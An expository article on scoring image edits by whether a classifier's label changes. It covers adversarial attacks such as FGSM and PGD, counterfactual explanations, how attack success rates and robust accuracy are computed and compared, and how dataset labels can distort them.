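# Judging image edits by whether a classifier changes its answer

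## What the test measures and why researchers use it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Researchers who alter pictures often score an edit by running a classifier on the picture before and after the edit and comparing the two labels. They count the edit as a success if the label changes, or if it changes to one they picked in advance. The classifier is usually a convolutional neural network (CNN), and it stays the same between the two runs. Researchers call it the target classifier because they want to change its answer.

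Researchers use the test for different purposes. Those who study adversarial attacks make small edits that cause a classifier to mislabel images people can still recognize easily. Those who build counterfactual explanations use edits to show how an image would have to differ for the classifier to give a different answer. Others use label changes to investigate what a network has learned.

### From pixels to a label

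A CNN receives an image as an array of numbers. Inception v3, a well-known network, takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 268,203 numbers in all. These values run from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file, and software often rescales them to between 0 and 1.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Gong, in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces a small design for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. It opens with two convolution layers of 64 filters each. A filter is a grid of weights, three by three here, that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so that the result is large wherever the image contains the pattern in the weights. A function named ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. A pooling layer keeps only the largest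 value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and the height. Two more convolution layers and another pooling layer follow, then two fully connected layers, in which every unit combines all the values from the layer before. What comes out at the end is ten numbers, one score $z_i$ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

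People commonly read these numbers as probabilities. The top class is the one with the largest probability, and $f(x)$ is the top class that classifier $f$ assigns to image $x$.

Comparing two top classes makes sense only if nothing but the image differs between the runs. The researcher therefore freezes the weights and keeps the preprocessing (the resizing, cropping and rescaling that turn an image file into the network's input) identical. The network also has to run in evaluation mode, because some components behave differently during training. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of the units on each pass (half of them in the networks on Gong's slides), so an unedited image could get different labels on two runs if dropout were still active.

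### The comparison

Let $E$ be the edit. A label change is then

$$f(E(x)) \neq f(x).$$

Attack papers mostly use a slightly different criterion. An untargeted attack succeeds if the edited image receives any class other than the correct one, $y$, so that $f(E(x)) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds if the edited image receives a class $t$ chosen in advance, so that $f(E(x)) = t$. Label change and untargeted success can differ when the classifier mislabels the original image. If it labels a cat "dog" before the edit and "cat" afterwards, the label has changed, but the untargeted attack has failed because the new label is correct. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that papers often require a correctly classified original but that some do not, which affects any success rate computed from the results.

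The test records only whether the label changes, so an edit that barely changes it counts as much as one that produces a confident mistake. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues noted that a defender can slightly adjust the classifier's threshold to undo an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary. They therefore designed their attack to look for confident mistakes.

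None of these formulas refers to what the edited picture shows. That requires the true label, which is the class that competent human viewers give to the edited image. Papers call the source of this label the oracle. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a "garbage class" to the oracle's possible outputs, for images that people could not sensibly label.

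Attack research mostly avoids asking the oracle by limiting the edit to a perturbation budget, the largest pixel change permitted under a stated norm (a way of measuring the size of a change). Under the most common choice, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every value in the image may change by that much at once. Other norms limit the total change or the number of pixels changed. Whether a budget is small depends on the images. A budget of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on the 0-to-1 scale would be glaring on a photograph, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed it for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on the grounds that its pixels are in effect either ink or no ink and people read the altered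 digits easily.

A claim about a classifier's resistance to edits also has to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can use its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only partial information, such as the classifier's answers to submitted images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full white-box access. If a claim omits the budget or the attacker's access, nobody can tell which experiment would refute it.

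### How an attack finds the edit

White-box attacks are effective because they use the gradient. Training a network requires a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct class, and an algorithm called backpropagation, which computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker runs the same algorithm but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value of the image's pixels. The resulting gradient has one entry per colour value, showing whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

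The standard attack built on this is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in one line, here with the current image explicit in the gradient:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the frozen weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the budget allows. Each round has three steps:

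1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, to find the direction in which the loss grows.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every colour value up or down by $\alpha$ accordingly.
3. Project the result back into the budget ($\Pi$): reset any value that has strayed too far from the original image to the nearest permitted value.

If a colour value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. It then stays at 108 because the projection cancels each further step. The attacker also clips values to the valid range, since an 8-bit image cannot contain a pixel value of 260, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen class $t$ and takes steps that decrease it instead of increasing it.

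The attack changes the image to increase the classifier's loss, and the researcher then checks whether the top class has changed. The label can't guide the search because it stays constant over large regions of image space and then jumps, so it doesn't indicate which direction to move. In principle, the outcome could depend heavily on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and found that the final losses for a given image were close together, with no extreme outliers. Rare points with a much higher loss could still exist, but the experiment ruled out that gradient methods would find them easily.

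### Where the test came from

The label change entered deep learning as a condition in an optimisation problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ such that the classifier gives it a chosen label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

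The second condition only ensures that the result is still an image. Exact solutions are hard to compute, so they approximated one with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, balancing the size of the change against the loss for label $l$. For every network and sample they studied, they found an altered image that the network misclassified and that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Their best-known figure shows ordinary photographs that AlexNet, a leading CNN of the time, labelled correctly before the edit and as "ostrich" after it.

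They also compared the optimised edits with random noise. Digits under Gaussian noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the right label 51% of the time. The optimised edits were far fainter, but they reduced accuracy to 0% on the networks they were made for. So the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the label will flip, and its direction matters a great deal.

L-BFGS was slow, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$ to the image, where $J$ is the loss. PGD repeats this step with a smaller step size and a projection. Their illustration shows a photograph that GoogLeNet labels "panda" before the step and "gibbon" after it. Surveys have reprinted it ever since, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). On CIFAR-10,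 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the step raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

To explain why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer, Goodfellow and colleagues started with a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. Because $n$ can be in the hundreds of thousands, the sum can grow a lot even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. Later authors have disputed that this is the whole cause, but the attack works whichever explanation is right.

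### Why it spread

Researchers use the test largely because it is quick to run and easy to repeat. Scoring an edited image takes one pass through the network, and the fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass to make the edit. Software libraries soon included ready-made attacks. In CleverHans, documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the fast gradient sign method is a single function call. Anyone with the same weights and edited images can rerun the comparison and get the same labels, which a panel of human judges can't guarantee.

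Researchers usually reason that the test needs no panel of human judges. Tramèr and colleagues trace this to a problem with the broadest definition of an adversarial example, which is an input on which the classifier and the oracle disagree, $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$. The definition was hard to use because someone has to supply $\mathcal{O}(x^*)$ for every new image. Researchers therefore settled for a change in the classifier's label within a small budget, and assumed that such a small edit leaves the true label unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described this substitution for training rather than scoring, replacing a human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The assumption is hard to dispute for a photograph and a budget of 8/255, but it is about how people would label the image, and running the classifier doesn't check that.

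### Four outcomes and one answer

Suppose the classifier labels the original image correctly. The edit may then change the classifier's label, the true label, both, or neither.

| | True label stays the same | True label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's label changes** | Adversarial edit: people still see the old class | The picture shows a new class and the classifier's answer has moved too |
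| **Classifier's label stays the same** | The edit makes no difference to either | The picture shows a new class and the classifier misses it |

An attacker wants to change the classifier's label without changing the true label, while the maker of a counterfactual edit normally wants to change both. The test compares only $f(x)$ and $f(E(x))$, so it shows whether the classifier's label changed (the rows of the table) but not whether the true label did (the columns). A successful attack and a successful counterfactual edit therefore get the same score. Even when both labels change, they may not match. For example, an edit can turn a 3 into what people read as a 5 while the classifier labels it an 8.

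Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier would label it a 7. The classifier was not a CNN, but the comparison of labels is the same. Plain gradient descent soon changed the label to 7, though the image only weakly resembled one. When they added a term that rewards similarity to real 7s, the image came to look like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Both edits count as successes under the test because the classifier's answer changed each time.

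*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows two edits to images of faces, both meant to move a classifier from "not smiling" to "smiling". One reshapes the mouth into a smile. The other makes a watermark more opaque and leaves the mouth unchanged. Delzer and Bender count only the first as a true counterfactual. This puts the watermark edit in the same category as invisible noise, although it is far more informative because it suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

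One might expect the method of making the edit to keep the two aims apart. Often it does not. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that both kinds of edit can come from the same optimisation problem:

$$\underset{x'}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}})$$

The edited image should stay close to the original $x$ and bring the classifier's output close to the desired class $y_{\text{des}}$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The literature on counterfactuals calls these requirements proximity and validity, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that an adversarial image often satisfies both. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) included PGD among the methods it compared for generating counterfactuals, and PGD produced images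 with noise laid over them. Methods designed for the task also have this problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) includes a comparison that shows every attempt on sixteen randomly drawn images, without filtering. Two established methods, DiME and ACE, flipped the classifier's answer on most samples through faint, low-contrast changes, so they would have done well if judged on flips alone.

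Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ formally. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning people can attach to the change. Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that always returns the true label. The optimisation would still find counterfactuals for it, such as a 9 that looks much like the original 3, but no adversarial example could exist, because the classifier is never wrong. Freiesleben concludes that the two differ because only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. On this view, the explainer need not require the true label to change along with the classifier's label, and the watermark edit is a good counterfactual for an engineer looking for faults.

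Freiesleben seems to have the stronger argument. The test would be enough by itself only if $f$ always agreed with the oracle, as the imaginary classifier does, because every label change would then reflect a change in what the picture shows. For a real CNN, someone or something other than $f$ has to supply the true label.

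## How a success rate is computed

Researchers usually run an attack on hundreds or thousands of images and report the share of edits that succeeded. They treat each image's dataset label as its correct class. The formulas below do the same, although some of these labels are wrong.

### The formulas

Take $N$ test images $x_i$ with dataset labels $y_i$. Let $C$ be the set of images that the target classifier labels correctly before any edit, and let $x_i'$ be the edited version of $x_i$. The untargeted attack success rate is

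$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i \in C : f(x_i') \neq y_i\}}{\#C}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". For the targeted rate, the condition in the numerator becomes $f(x_i') = t_i$, where $t_i$ is the class chosen in advance for image $i$.

A researcher who wants the new answer to be a confident one can add a threshold $\kappa$ on its probability:

$$\text{ASR}_\kappa = \frac{\#\{i \in C : f(x_i') = t_i \ \text{ and } \ p_{t_i}(x_i') \geq \kappa\}}{\#C}$$

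The choice of threshold can greatly change the success rate. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel per image and got a wrong answer for 68.36% of images from a version of CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They separately reported the average probability of the wrong class, which was 73.22% on CIFAR-10 but only 22.91% on ImageNet, where probability is divided among a thousand classes and the top class can have a small share. With that average, at most 46% of the ImageNet successes can have reached a probability of one half, so a threshold of $\kappa = 0.5$ would cut the success rate from 16.04% to 7.4% or less.

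Robust accuracy looks at the same experiment from the defender's side and uses all $N$ images:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f \text{ gives } y_i \text{ for } x_i \text{ and for every edit tried on it}\}}{N}$$

"Every edit tried" matters because attacks often start from a random point, and researchers repeat them. In one experiment, *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced a black-box attack of that name, counted an image as lost if any of 50 runs fooled the classifier. The full definition covers every edit within the budget, so the measured share of images that survive can be too high but not too low. How far off it is depends on how good the attack is.

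Besides label change and untargeted success, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, list a third criterion, which requires the classifier's new answer to differ from the true label of the edited image rather than from $y_i$. They note that the three criteria nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the edit is too small to change what the picture shows.

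### Which images go in the denominator

Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images, and the classifier labels 800 of them correctly before the attack. After the attack, it still labels 300 of those 800 correctly and mislabels the other 500. It gives 120 of those 500 the class the researcher assigned to them in advance. It mislabels the remaining 200 images both before and after the attack.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
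|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the attack | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Error rate after the attack | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Untargeted success rate | 500 / 800 | 62.5% |
| Targeted success rate | 120 / 800 | 15% |
| Robust accuracy | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |

All five figures are correct, and a paper could put any of the last four in its abstract. The 70% is the most likely to mislead if someone presents it as a success rate, because an attack that did nothing would score 20% by the same count. Another possible measure is the share of all 1,000 images whose label changed. From the numbers above, we can tell only that this share is between 50% and 70%, because any number of the 200 misclassified images may have moved from one wrong class to another.

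Success rate and robust accuracy are tied together by the clean accuracy, which is the share of unedited images that the classifier labels correctly:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

In the example, $0.8 \times 0.375 = 0.3$. Now take a second classifier with a clean accuracy of 40% and an attack success rate of 50%. It resists the attack better than the first when judged by success rate (50% against 62.5%), but its robust accuracy is only 20% because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. Readers need the clean accuracy to convert between success rate and robust accuracy.

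*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) skips misclassified images "for the problem to be non-trivial". *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty black-box attacks, also excludes them in its formula for the success rate.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, approach the problem from the other end. They object that the usual rate rewards attacks on classifiers that were already doing badly, and they propose correcting it for the error on unedited images. If $\xi$ is the success rate on edited images and $\xi_b$ is the rate at which unedited images "succeed", their score is

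$$\xi^2 - \xi_b^2$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the attack does worse than leaving the images alone. In the worked example it is $0.7^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.45$, while plain subtraction would give 0.5. Fenaux and Kerschbaum considered plain subtraction but believe that the squared version captures the trade-offs more fairly. The difference of squares equals $(\xi - \xi_b)(\xi + \xi_b)$, the plain difference multiplied by the sum of the two rates, so a ten-point gain counts for more when the rates are high. Two attacks on the same classifier rank in the same order under either version. Squaring makes the score harder to interpret, because 0.45 is not the share of anything.

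The correction can still change how a result looks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list an attack named LGV, which makes its edits on other networks and relies on them transferring, with a success rate of 45.4% against Inception v3. The network's error on unedited images was 23.81%, which brings the score down to 0.149. If the 45.4% covers all images, and the misclassified ones stayed misclassified, LGV made the network wrong on about 28% of the images it had classified correctly. But if the original experiment had already left out the misclassified images, the correction accounts for the same errors twice. Fenaux and Kerschbaum took the 23.81% from a different paper, as they did when a paper gave no error rate. They were comparing work published in 2022 or later, so some recent papers still omit accuracy on unedited images.

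For most purposes it seems better to report the success rate over $C$ together with the clean accuracy. Those two numbers contain all the information in the corrected score, and each has an obvious meaning.

### Which class the attacker aims for

A targeted success rate depends on how the target class is chosen. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner report results for three methods. In the average case, the researcher picks the target at random from the incorrect classes. In the other two, the researcher attacks every incorrect class and reports the easiest one (the best case for the attacker) or the hardest one (the worst case). Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the best case requires no change to 20% of the images, so the rate again depends on whether those images are counted.

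Trying every class is practical with ten classes but not with a thousand, so for ImageNet Carlini and Wagner drew 100 target classes at random and took the easiest and hardest of those. This usually makes the easiest case look harder and the hardest case look easier than they are, because 100 random classes have only about a one in ten chance of including the easiest of the 999 wrong ones.

The policies can give very different success rates for the same edits and network, as the one-pixel attack shows. Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each CIFAR-10 image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if at least one worked. This gave a success rate of 68.71% on one of their three networks. On that network, the attacks could change the average image's classification to 1.9 other classes. If that average covers all the images, a randomly chosen target would have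 worked about 21% of the time (1.9 out of 9).

In some tests, targeted attacks succeed almost as often as untargeted ones but take much more effort. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) introduced ZO-ADMM, an attack that has no access to the classifier's gradients and estimates them by querying it with slightly different images and comparing the scores it returns. Against Inception v3 on ImageNet, ZO-ADMM succeeded on 98% of untargeted attempts and 97% of attempts with a random target. The untargeted attempts took an average of 891 queries to reach their first success, and the targeted ones took 16,058, about 18 times as many.

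Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much more an attacker has to change an image to get a particular wrong class instead of any wrong class. Across image sets of increasing resolution, they found that the extra change was modest and shrank as the images got larger. They measured the size of the edit with the $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of all squared changes). A small edit that produces the chosen class can still be hard to find for an attacker who can only send queries, so their finding need not conflict with the previous point.

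An attack that fails to produce the intended wrong answer may still produce another wrong answer, so it's worth reporting both the targeted and untargeted success rates. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) put black and white stickers on real traffic signs and ran a sign classifier on 90 photographs of them. The targeted rate was 95.56% and the untargeted rate was 100%, because the classifier gave a wrong answer other than the intended one for four photographs.

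### How many images stand behind the figure

Test images are a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. The usual way to show by how much is a confidence interval. For $n$ attempts with an observed rate $\hat{p}$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Ninety successes in 100 trials give an interval from about 83% to 94%. Nine hundred in 1,000 give 88% to 92%. The relevant $n$ is the number of images in the denominator, so for the success rate in the worked example it is 800 and not 1,000.

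The simpler textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is unreliable for success rates near 100%, which attack papers often report. If all 100 attempts succeed, it has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from about 96% to 100%. The ImageNet rates for ZO-ADMM come from 100 images. With that many images, a 98% success rate has an interval from 93% to 99%, which overlaps with the interval for a perfect score, so the difference between the two scores means little.

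These intervals assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Zhao and Stamm's 90 photographs show six physical signs, each attacked with 15 target classes. If the 90 attempts are treated as independent, 86 successes give an interval of 89% to 98%. But a seventh sign with an unusual shape or colour could behave quite differently, and the formula doesn't account for that. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests of ZO-ADMM have the same problem, because the 1,800 attacks per dataset used only 200 images, with nine targets each. If some images are easy to push to any target, the 1,800 results contain much less information than results from 1,800 separate images would. A careful researcher would resample whole images, keeping each image's nine results together, to see how much the rate varies.

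The choice of dataset can affect the success rate more than any of this. The one-pixel attack's 68.71% came from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle, which included images that had already been rotated, clipped, blurred or given bad pixels. Su and colleagues got 22.60% on the original test images, using what appears to be the same network. They also restricted the attack more tightly in that test, so the images may not account for the whole drop.

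### Equal budgets and equal queries

An attacker who may change more of the image will succeed more often, and so will one who may try for longer. Mahmood and Rathbun write this into the success rate for black-box attacks. An attempt counts only if it meets up to three conditions:

1. The classifier gives the edited image a wrong class.
2. The attack found the edit within $q$ queries.
3. The edit stays within the budget, $\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$.

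Two success rates are comparable only if both experiments imposed the same conditions with the same values of $q$, $p$ and $\varepsilon$. Mahmood and Rathbun surveyed twenty attacks and classified only two as imposing all three conditions.

Their example compares two attacks on Inception v3. They report a 92.2% success rate for the Square Attack, which had to keep its edits within an $\ell_2$ budget, and 100% for ZO-ADMM, which, on their reading, only had to produce a wrong answer. The rates make ZO-ADMM look far stronger, but the Square Attack faced the harder task.

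The principle is right, but several of the survey's details differ from the original papers. The Square Attack adds random coloured squares to an image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. *Square Attack* reports a failure rate of 7.1% on Inception v3 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, which means 92.9% success. The attack was also limited to 10,000 queries per image, which the survey's classification omits. ZO-ADMM did have a budget, 0.05 per colour value under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Its 100% success rate is for a second version of the attack, which uses only the classifier's top class, not its scores. The version that uses scores, as the Square Attack does, reached 98%, which is also the figure in the survey's own results table.

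| Attack on Inception v3, untargeted | Attacker sees | Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | $\ell_2$, 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 |
| Square Attack | Scores | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 |
| ZO-ADMM | Scores | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 98% | 891 |
| ZO-ADMM | Top class only | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 100% | 11,742 |

The two middle rows are the closest to a fair comparison, and there the order reverses. The Square Attack has a slightly higher success rate and needs less than a quarter of the queries. The difference in success rates is weak evidence because ZO-ADMM's rate comes from 100 images, but the difference in queries is unlikely to be due to chance. The last row is the least comparable. That version of ZO-ADMM starts from a picture that already has the wrong class and makes it resemble the original, so it "succeeds" immediately.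 It needed an average of 11,742 queries to reduce the edit to the size that an older attack, ZOO, reached at its first success. That average is above the Square Attack's query limit.

The table's two budgets also allow different edits. If each of Inception v3's 268,203 input values moves by 0.05, the $\ell_2$ size of the edit is $0.05 \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 26$, about five times the $\ell_2$ budget of 5. Spread evenly, that budget allows each value to move by less than 0.01. But an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can concentrate the change on a small patch and move values there by more than 0.05, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. Since each budget allows edits that the other forbids, no conversion makes success rates under the two norms equivalent.

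Researchers normally average query counts over successful attempts only, which can make an attack look more efficient if it fails on the hard images. In the $\ell_2$ test on Inception v3, a rival attack, SimBA-DCT, averaged 651 queries and the Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA-DCT's average left out the 35.5% of images on which it failed. *Square Attack* therefore also gives averages for the images on which all three attacks in the test succeeded. On those images, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and the Square Attack averaged 352.

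When every attack reaches 100%, the success rate can't distinguish them, so researchers measure the size of the edits instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports 100% success on all eleven networks it tests and ranks the networks by average edit size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fix a success rate and measure how large the edits must be to reach it. This works as long as the success rate is also stated. Mahmood and Rathbun object that the papers on two attacks, qFool and GeoDA, give the median edit size for a fixed number of queries, which doesn't show how many of the edited images fooled the classifier.

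Reports of physical attacks also need to state which views were counted, because one object can yield any number of pictures. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack on a program that recognises vehicles in radar images. The attacker places metal reflectors on and around the vehicle without knowing where the radar will pass. Their main result is a fooling rate of 69.1% across continuous paths of viewing angles, for four reflectors and white-box access to a network named AConvNet. The number of reflectors serves as the budget. The rate is calculated over viewing angles rather than vehicles. An attack that fools the classifier from two angles out of three may be useless or sufficient, depending on how many times the radar observes the vehicle.

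### Near-synonyms

A success rate counts every changed label equally, so an edit that makes a classifier call a mug a "cup" counts as much as one that makes it call the mug a "turnip". Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) object to this in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. They agree that a robust system should avoid every flip, but argue that mistaking one breed of dog for another is rarely as serious as misreading a stop sign. The problem is pronounced on ImageNet because about 12% of its classes are dogs. When they attacked GoogLeNet with edits tailored to each image, a large share of the misclassified dogs were labeled as other breeds.

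They propose three measures, and tested them with seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images.

The simplest measure is the fooling rate at rank $K$, or FR@K, which is the share of attacks that push the original class out of the classifier's top $K$ answers. With $K = 1$ this is the ordinary success rate. As $K$ grows, attacks with similar success rates get very different results. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest edit that crosses a decision boundary, almost always swapped only the first and second answers, and it never pushed the original class below third place. Mopuri and colleagues summarise FR@K for $K$ up to 100 as the area under a curve, which on GoogLeNet was 0.83 for PGD and 0.02 for DeepFool.

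Their second measure uses the meaning of the labels. WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and the Wu-Palmer similarity of two words depends on how far down the hierarchy their closest common ancestor lies:

$$\text{Wup}(a, b) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the closest common ancestor}}{\text{depth}(a) + \text{depth}(b)}$$

A flip counts only if the similarity between the old and new labels is below a threshold. Mopuri and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 because 95% of pairs of ImageNet classes fall below it, but anyone deploying a classifier could choose a different value. Universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds to every image, scored highest by this measure. They tend to change the labels of all kinds of images to the same few classes, which are usually unrelated to the original.

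Words that are far apart in WordNet may still name things that look alike. Brain coral and jackfruit have a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.46, but both have the same bumpy surface. The third measure therefore compares classes by appearance, using the network itself. The last layer has a list of weights $W_i$ for each class, which works as a template for that class, and the visual similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

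$$\text{Vis}(i, j) = \frac{W_i^{\top} W_j}{\lVert W_i \rVert \, \lVert W_j \rVert}$$

A flip counts only if the similarity between the two classes is below 0.1, as it is for 95% of pairs. Brain coral and jackfruit score 0.23, so a flip between them does not count.

The third measure is somewhat circular, since the classifier under attack is also used to determine which of its own mistakes are understandable. Mopuri and colleagues reply that their four networks gave largely the same similarities. But networks trained on the same pictures could well have the same flaws, so this doesn't show that people would see the resemblance.

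A second reservation is that the measures partly reflect how an attack is designed. DeepFool does little damage by all three measures because it stops at the nearest boundary, and the nearest class is usually a similar one. It also did not work under the budget that limited PGD in the same tests. Its low severity score therefore does not show that the network can only be fooled into harmless errors. The measures are most informative when the attacks have the same budget and each tries to do as much damage as it can. For targeted attacks, Mopuri and colleagues suggest the reverse adjustment, counting a miss as a success if the new label is close enough to the target.

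### Wrong labels and crowded pictures

All of this assumes that $y_i$ is correct and is the only correct answer. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but that label is sometimes wrong, and some pictures have more than one correct label.

Wrong labels in the dataset can distort both the success rate and the clean accuracy. For example, a photograph of a cup may be labeled "bowl". If the classifier outputs "bowl", the image counts as correctly classified and enters the denominator of the success rate. An edit that changes the output to "cup" then counts as a successful attack, even though the new answer is right. If the classifier outputs "cup" for the unedited image, that answer counts as an error, which lowers the clean accuracy and excludes the image from the success rate. Part of the 20% error in the worked example could consist of correct answers counted as errors in this way.

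Pictures with several objects are a subtler source of false successes because their labels are correct but incomplete. Mopuri and colleagues observe that ImageNet's pictures of eggnog nearly always include a bowl or something like it, and that networks therefore confuse "eggnog" with "mixing bowl". If an edit changes the answer from one to the other and the picture shows both, a person would accept either answer. Attacks that change the answer to the classifier's second choice seem especially likely to produce such false successes, since the second choice will often be the other object.

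The obvious repair is to replace the single label $y_i$ with a set $Y_i$ of all the labels that people would accept for the image, and to count a success only if the classifier moves from inside the set to outside it:

$$f(x_i) \in Y_i \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_i') \notin Y_i$$

If 40 of the 500 successes in the worked example were answers that people would accept, and the denominator stayed the same, the success rate would fall from 62.5% to 57.5%. Someone has to look at the images to build the sets of acceptable answers. Checking only the successes takes much less work and catches the cases that inflate the rate, but it misses images that a wrong label kept out of the denominator.

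Choosing target classes at random avoids most of the problem without any new labels. A class picked at random from the 999 others will only occasionally be a near-synonym of the original or the name of something else in the picture, so a success against a random target is very likely to be a real error. An untargeted attack can succeed by reaching the nearest class, which is the most likely to be a synonym, the name of a second object, or the correct label for a mislabeled image.

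## When the same classifier guides the edit and scores it

In a white-box attack, the researcher uses the target classifier first to find the edit and then to score it. Many researchers who make counterfactual edits do the same. A changed label is then a weak check, because the researcher searched for an edit that would change it. Such an edit can change the label without changing anything a person would notice.

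### The linear case

Take a classifier that computes one score from the $n$ colour values of an image and answers according to whether the score is positive:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

An edit adds $\eta_i$ to each value, with $|\eta_i| \leq \varepsilon$. The score then moves by

$$\sum_i w_i \eta_i \;\leq\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\eta_i| \;\leq\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, so no edit within the budget raises the score more than this one. The resulting increase is the $\varepsilon m n$ that Goodfellow and colleagues described, where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

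A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ colour values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.0314$, the sign-aligned edit moves the score by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.96$.
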